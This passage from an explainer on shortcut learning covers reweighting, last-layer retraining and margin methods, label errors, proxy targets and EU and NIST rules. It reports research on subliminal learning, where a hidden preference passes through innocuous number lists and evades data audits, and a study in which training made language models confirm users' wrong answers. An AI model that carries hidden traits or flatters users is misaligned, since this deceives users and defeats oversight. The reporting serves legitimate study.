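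When the data contains only a few counterexamples, developers can give them more weight in training. In the standard version of Waterbirds, for example, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures have the wrong background for the bird, and 56 of those show a water bird on land.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a method called group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation"). It divides the cases into groups by label and shortcut, and minimises the average loss of the worst group instead of the average over all cases:

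$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$. Suppose 95% of the cases are ordinary and 5% are counterexamples. Suppose also that a background rule has a loss of 0.1 on the ordinary cases and 2.0 on the counterexamples, while a shape rule has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. The background rule has the lower average loss (0.195 versus 0.305), so ordinary training favors it. The shape rule has the lower worst-group loss (0.4 versus 2.0), so group DRO favors it.

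In practice, the program keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes a case from a randomly chosen group and makes the adjustments

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss. Between the two adjustments, it rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Groups with a high loss gain weight, and their cases then have more influence on the parameters.

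With the usual training settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The networks had fitted nearly every training picture, including the counterexamples, so no group had a high loss for the method to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, which prevented the networks from fitting every picture. With the new objective, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalties reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, because it kept the average loss low by sacrificing accuracy on the smallest groups. The improvement therefore required both the penalty and the new objective, which fits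 the earlier explanation that a network can memorise counterexamples instead of learning from them.

A simpler alternative is to draw training cases equally often from each group. After more tuning, this method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. But on a sentence-pair task it scored 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training (66.4%), while group DRO scored 77.7%.

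Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, which means labeling 162,770 photographs for CelebA. It also lowers average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the last layer

A typical classifier turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network that relies on the background may also have learned to recognise the bird, but given the bird's features too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for this in the network trained on pictures whose background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38.4% in the worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background.

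Their method keeps the features and replaces the weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out cases with group labels, keep all those from the smallest group, and draw the same number from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit new weights to this balanced set of $m$ cases by minimising

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot h(x_i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

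The second term, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes the weights of unnecessary features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and average the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The training cases need no group labels, and the retraining is quick because it changes only one layer.

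Last-layer retraining can't help if the network never learned the intended feature. Alavi trained small networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, each of which indicated the correct animal 95% of the time. Last-layer retraining reached 43.6% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 70.9% for networks trained on pictures in which all four shortcuts were random.

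Kirichenko and colleagues' bird and celebrity networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably gave them useful features. They also found the intended feature in some networks without pretraining, but not in a task where a very easy handwritten digit always matched a much harder photograph.

### Controlling the margin

The third method replaces log-loss, whose preference for large margins can favour a shortcut. A model that uses a perfect intended feature can give every case the same margin, whereas a shortcut tends to produce large margins on ordinary cases and small ones on counterexamples. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that are lowest at a moderate margin. One of them adds a penalty on the square of the model's score:

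$$\ell=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-yf(x)}\big)+\lambda f(x)^2$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.41 at a margin of about 1.18. At a margin of 5 it is 2.51, although the log-loss alone would be almost zero. Another of the four uses ordinary log-loss up to a chosen margin $u$ and then reverses it, so a margin of $u+1$ has the same loss as one of $u-1$.

The table compares worst-group accuracy under ordinary training with the result of each method. For margin control, it uses the squared penalty.

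| Method | Cases that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and held-out | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Held-out | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Margin control (Puli and colleagues) | Held-out, for choosing settings | 70.8% → 80.5% | 72.8% → 81.4% |
| Margin control (Puli and colleagues) | None | 69.1% → 78.7% | 57.5% → 70.3% |

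The starting figures differ because the researchers tuned ordinary training differently, so the gain within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training when they used group labels to choose the settings and when to stop, and 57.5% when they didn't. They did only two runs of each, and the results varied a lot, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, some of the apparent improvement from a training method may come from better tuning.

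Margin control is the least effective of the three, but it is the only one that doesn't require someone to identify the shortcut. Puli and colleagues designed it for tasks in which the intended feature determines the label. When the shortcut carries information about the label that the intended feature doesn't, as surgical ink can, it isn't clear that training should aim for equal margins.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

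Real data usually contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reported that mitigating one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on others. Its test set, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. Alavi later used UrbanCars to test Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the cases that the first one got wrong. The method removed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object.

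Alavi explains this with a linear model, in which the intended feature and any shortcuts that point to the right label add to the margin, and shortcuts that point to the wrong label subtract from it. Suppose the intended feature contributes 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. The table gives the margins before and after the developers remove one shortcut, where a negative margin means the model makes a mistake.

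| Picture | Both shortcuts in use | Watermark removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts right | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background wrong | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Only the watermark wrong | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both shortcuts wrong | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

When only the background is wrong, the model uses the watermark to classify the picture correctly. Removing the watermark makes the model fail, even though it relies on the background no more than before. So a wider gap doesn't always mean that a model has started to rely more on the other shortcut.

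The worst case still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this linear model it never gets worse as developers remove more shortcuts. Removing only the background is enough here, because the intended feature then outweighs the watermark.

Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs where the background and a watermark were shortcuts. Randomising the watermark in every training picture lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was wrong, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The results for the four-shortcut pictures of cats and dogs also mostly followed the theory. Alavi discloses that AI tools formulated claims, drafted proofs and helped run the experiments, so independent checks would be useful.

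To randomise a shortcut, developers need edits that leave the intended feature unchanged. Alavi took the bird pictures with only the background randomised and, in 5% of the edited pictures, replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. On the standard Waterbirds pictures, worst-group accuracy was 94.0% with exact background swaps and 80.0% with edits by an image generator. The generator rarely damaged the bird but often failed to change the background.

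### Which methods hold up

Alavi also compared the older methods under the same conditions, running each one three times. Spawrious, in the last column, is a set of pictures in which class and location are correlated in a more complicated way.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% | 26.6% |
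| Group DRO | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 44.1% |

Last-layer retraining and group DRO do well on the first three datasets, but both score below 50% on Spawrious. Just Train Twice depends heavily on tuning. It scores 49.8% on CelebA here, but the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues lists it at 81.1%. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, its score fell from 75.2% to 53.3% when the settings were chosen without group labels.

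Some newer methods try to find the groups themselves. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes one that matches or slightly outperforms methods that use labelled held-out cases on Waterbirds. It does about as well as they do on CelebA, but worse on another benchmark. Larger training steps may also help. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large steps make networks more robust to shortcuts, which agrees with Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large steps keep margins from growing. The paper recommends well-chosen step sizes as a baseline for judging new methods.

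Benchmarks may make all these methods look better than they would in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* argues that the usual held-out sets contain so many counterexamples to the shortcut that tuning becomes artificially easy. In a real project, the shortcut is likely to be just as strong in the held-out cases as in the training data. If those cases include only a handful of counterexamples, developers have little data for tuning and almost none for retraining the last layer.

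### Larger models and more varied data

Many people hope that larger models and more varied training data will make these remedies unnecessary. The evidence is better for variety than for size. Varied biographies helped a language model retrieve facts, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) found that a trained model became more robust when it was corrected with a larger and more diverse set of cases.

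Variety can help even when nobody has identified the shortcut. Alavi trained a model on sentence pairs rewritten in twelve ways, none chosen to match a suspected shortcut. Accuracy on a test in which shared words are misleading rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, which leaves most of the problem unsolved. The gain was slightly larger than with rewrites selected by an automatic search.

Variety in the training data also has to make the particular shortcut unreliable. In another experiment, Alavi put eight artificial shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them. On pictures in which only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42 points. Training with the first four randomised had not taught the networks to ignore shortcuts in general. The networks were small and the patterns artificial, so a large model with broad earlier training might do better.

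*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) compares image classifiers of different sizes that can recognise some objects from a few of a picture's spatial frequencies (roughly, its coarse or fine detail). ResNet-50 has more capacity than ResNet-18, but it still used such shortcuts for many classes, including zebras and container ships. Both networks are small by current standards.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports evidence from Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In post-training, developers teach a language model how to respond, after its initial training on a large body of text. All three models were post-trained on the same example answers and picked up accidental patterns from them. For instance, they tended to give short replies in Malay and Indonesian, and to use a particular format for a mathematics solution when the question came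 with a character's backstory. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the largest had clearly learned them too, and the researchers saw no obvious trend with size.

This is good evidence against the claim that size alone solves the problem, because the models had the same post-training examples. It doesn't show that more varied examples would fail. A better mix of Malay answers might well have prevented the short replies, but someone would first have had to notice that the existing answers were short.

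Choosing a different post-training method doesn't reliably prevent a model from relying on shortcuts either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with two methods that use judgements of which answers are better. It tested each method with a weak shortcut (10%) and a strong one (90%). The models often, but not always, did worse with the strong shortcut. The two judgement-based methods were relatively robust on mathematics, but no method was best on every task.

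Another option is to train a model to give consistent answers, which needs hardly any labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had trained some of the models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance predicted the rating, then reversed this link in the test. Consistency training made little difference to these models' use of the shortcut, which is unsurprising because a model can follow a shortcut consistently. The researchers had trained other models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and these models then confirmed wrong answers too. All seven methods strengthened this tendency more often than they weakened it.

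## What a trustworthy model needs besides good data

The remedies for shortcuts work much better when the labels are right. For example, Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the pictures the first model got wrong. Suppose 20 of those pictures are real counterexamples, such as cows on sand, and 30 are camels mislabelled "cow". The second model then trains more on wrong labels than on useful exceptions, so checking the labels is worthwhile even when the main worry is a shortcut.

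### What better data buys

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong. The researchers used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them.

A wrong test label usually costs a model a point for a correct answer. Suppose a test has two classes and a share $e$ of wrong labels. A model with true accuracy $a$, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the wrong labels, scores

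$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

With $e=0.033$, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 92.0%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 87.4%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. This fits the paper's finding that correcting the labels left the ranking of models unchanged. The ranking could change if one model had learned to repeat the labelling mistakes, because the faulty test would count those mistakes as correct answers.

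Choosing better training examples can help as much as correcting bad ones. For instance, a language model improved far more on real-world benchmarks after training on logic problems that included "all" and "some" than after training on if-then rules alone. Neither set had wrong labels, so the gain came from richer content.

Neglecting the data can ruin a project. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI systems for purposes such as cancer detection and road safety. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes a series of later problems, and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

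One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers told the team that the predictions were wrong, and the team's data turned out to be missing most of the poaching attacks. More complete records would have addressed this directly. The percentages need some care, though, because the interviews were about data problems and relied on people's memories. They show that such problems are common, but not what share of all failures they cause.

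### Where flawless data are not enough

Data collection is only one step in building a model. Each of the other steps can go wrong even if every record is correct, and the table gives one example for each.

| Step | A failure that correct records would not prevent |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The labels accurately record the wrong quantity |
| Setting the objective | The loss treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad |
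| Training | The same data produce different behaviour under different settings |
| Evaluation | The shortcut works in the test as well as in training |
| Deployment | The clinic's pictures have dust on them and the training pictures had none |
| Monitoring | The world changes and nobody notices that the model has stopped working |

### Choosing the target

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The programs give every patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores get priority.

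Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used program of this kind. They compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score actually were, using evidence such as signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected for extra help instead of 17.7%, with the same number of places.

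The program predicted each patient's future health costs, which its developers used as a stand-in for illness. But the health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care, so equally ill patients can have different costs.

Better records would not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness for one group of patients and $1,500 for another, and the program offers help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. Patients in the first group qualify with three illnesses, while those in the second need four, even if every bill is correct, both groups are equally large and the program predicts every cost to the dollar.

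The developers had trained the program to predict cost, so it was not taking a shortcut by doing so. A test on data from the same source would not have revealed the problem, because the correct answers in that test would also have been costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the program's scores with something it had not learned to predict.

Cost figures are arguably bad data for finding sick people, since data quality depends on the purpose. Inspecting the records can't show whether they suit that purpose, so somebody has to judge what the labels stand for. Replacing cost with the number of diagnosed illnesses would probably be an improvement, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people who rarely see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses.

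### Setting the objective

Even with the right target, developers still have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. One person Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a patient with an eye disease may go blind if a model wrongly clears them. An unnecessary referral usually does much less harm.

Let $p$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the patient has the disease. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the doctor should refer the patient when $p$ is above 50%. If a missed case is ten times as bad, the doctor should refer when

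$$10p>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 9\%$$

A patient with a 20% chance of disease goes home if the two mistakes are weighted equally, but gets a referral if a missed disease counts ten times as much as a false alarm. That factor of ten isn't in the photographs or their labels. Even weighing the mistakes properly doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. The agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward, but the reward was consistent with more than one goal.

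### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

Training can even pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The experiment uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student, and has five steps:

1. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
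3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The experimenters fine-tune the student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found no evidence of such transfer between different models, so a shared base model appears important. Most later experiments also use a student that starts as a copy of the teacher.

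The lists do contain a statistical signal. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to "divergence tokens". A token is a small piece of text, such as a digit, and a divergence token is one where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different continuations. Only about 5% to 18% of the tokens are divergence tokens, but when the researchers excluded them from training, most of the transfer disappeared. A person reading the lists would see ordinary numbers, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* warns that a standard audit of the training data would not catch the signal.

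Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how much the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a cheap method that leaves the model's original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them. For a matrix of parameters $W_0$, the result is

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 16,000.

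For each data set, Nief and colleagues collected 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the model fine-tuned on its lists was Qwen2.5-7B. Before fine-tuning, "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of Qwen's answers about its favourite animal. The table gives the percentage after fine-tuning.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
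| Answers containing "wolf" | 1.0% | 9.1% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins did not transfer at any rank. (The counts are slightly rough, because they miss related answers such as "wolverine", which the wolf-trained models often gave.)

This looks like another case of underspecification. The student could fit the lists by learning which digits are common, or by adopting a preference that happens to produce similar digits. Nief and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though they don't know why some training runs reach one solution and some reach the other. The rank, which isn't a property of the data, clearly has an influence.

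The preference also depended heavily on the text before the question. In one test, the experimenters began every training example with a line telling the Qwen model that it was ChatGPT. With a rank of 8, the finished model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the question followed the same line, but in 0.9% when the line correctly called it Qwen. A developer who tested the model only with its usual Qwen line would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

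Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their evidence is good for the open models they tested. But they acknowledge that Cloud and colleagues got the most reliable results with OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so the conclusion may not apply there. The effect also extends beyond preferences for animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10, so some were too small to matter much.

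Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer. Both are sensible precautions for developers who train on another model's output, as is recording which model produced the data. Filtering out forbidden content is not enough, because the transfer occurred in these experiments even when no such content remained in the data.

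### Evaluation, deployment and monitoring

Tests on data from other sources or on deliberately edited examples catch some of the shortcuts missed by tests on data from the same source as the training data. But even a careful evaluation shows only how the model behaves under the conditions tested.

Sambasivan and colleagues describe models for detecting eye disease whose developers trained them on noise-free images to get high performance. In use, the models failed when images had small specks of dust on them. Cleaning up the training images had made them less like the pictures that clinics take. A few practitioners in the study deliberately added noisy images instead, and one remarked that this often lowers the quality of the data set but makes the model better. By a broader definition, the noisy set has higher quality because it is more representative, but a developer who only counts defects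 would wrongly choose the clean set.

Data can also come from the wrong place. A clean-energy team trained a model on satellite images of the northeastern United States, then couldn't use it at the intended location because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. A few test images from that location might have revealed this before the team did most of the work.

Some problems arise only after a model goes into use. In India, a road-safety system failed to detect traffic violations after the weather moved a camera very slightly. A system for finding landslides compared pictures from before and after an event, and mistook new houses and roads for landslides. The training pictures could have been perfect in both cases. In the interviews, 54.7% of participants reported failures caused by contact with the physical world, more than any other kind. These failures took up to two or three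 years to appear.

Monitoring is harder than repeating the original test, because new cases arrive without labels. A hospital may not learn for months whether a patient the model cleared was healthy. Until then, its staff can watch for changes such as darker images or a sudden rise in positive results. This can reveal a new X-ray machine, but not a shortcut that the model has used since the first day. Staff can also pay experts to label a small random sample of new cases.

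### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used for biometric identification. Article 10 requires data sets for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

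Besides cleaning, the article requires developers to have suitable practices for recording where the data came from, looking for biases and gaps, and stating their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under that last requirement, the developers of the health-cost program would have had to write down their assumption that cost stands for illness, which an auditor could then question. Recording the data's origins also helps against subliminal learning, where knowing the source of the numbers is more informative than examining the numbers themselves.

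Article 15 covers the finished system. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, a commentary in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, explains that a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, so a single test before release isn't enough. In the instructions for use, providers must also state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a summary by the compliance service myctrl.tools, adds that the system must withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies. A cow on a beach is none of these, so a system that relies on grass to identify cows could still meet that requirement.

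No provider has to comply with either article yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

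The same regulation widens an exception that lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the makers and users of other AI systems. Testers need such data because they cannot compare a model's results for Black and white patients without knowing each patient's race.

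The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, documenting the limits on how far the results generalise, and monitoring the system in operation. This covers more of the steps in the table than checking the data would, but the framework sets no pass mark.

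Complying with either set of rules does not show which feature a model relies on. An inspector can confirm that a hospital's X-rays are accurate, that the developers recorded their origin and that the stated accuracy matches the test results. The pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital might pass all of these checks. An inspector might also demand an outside test or a test with edited images, depending on how regulators interpret words like "appropriate". The technical standards that should help providers comply with the EU requirements are late, which the EU gives as one reason for moving the dates.
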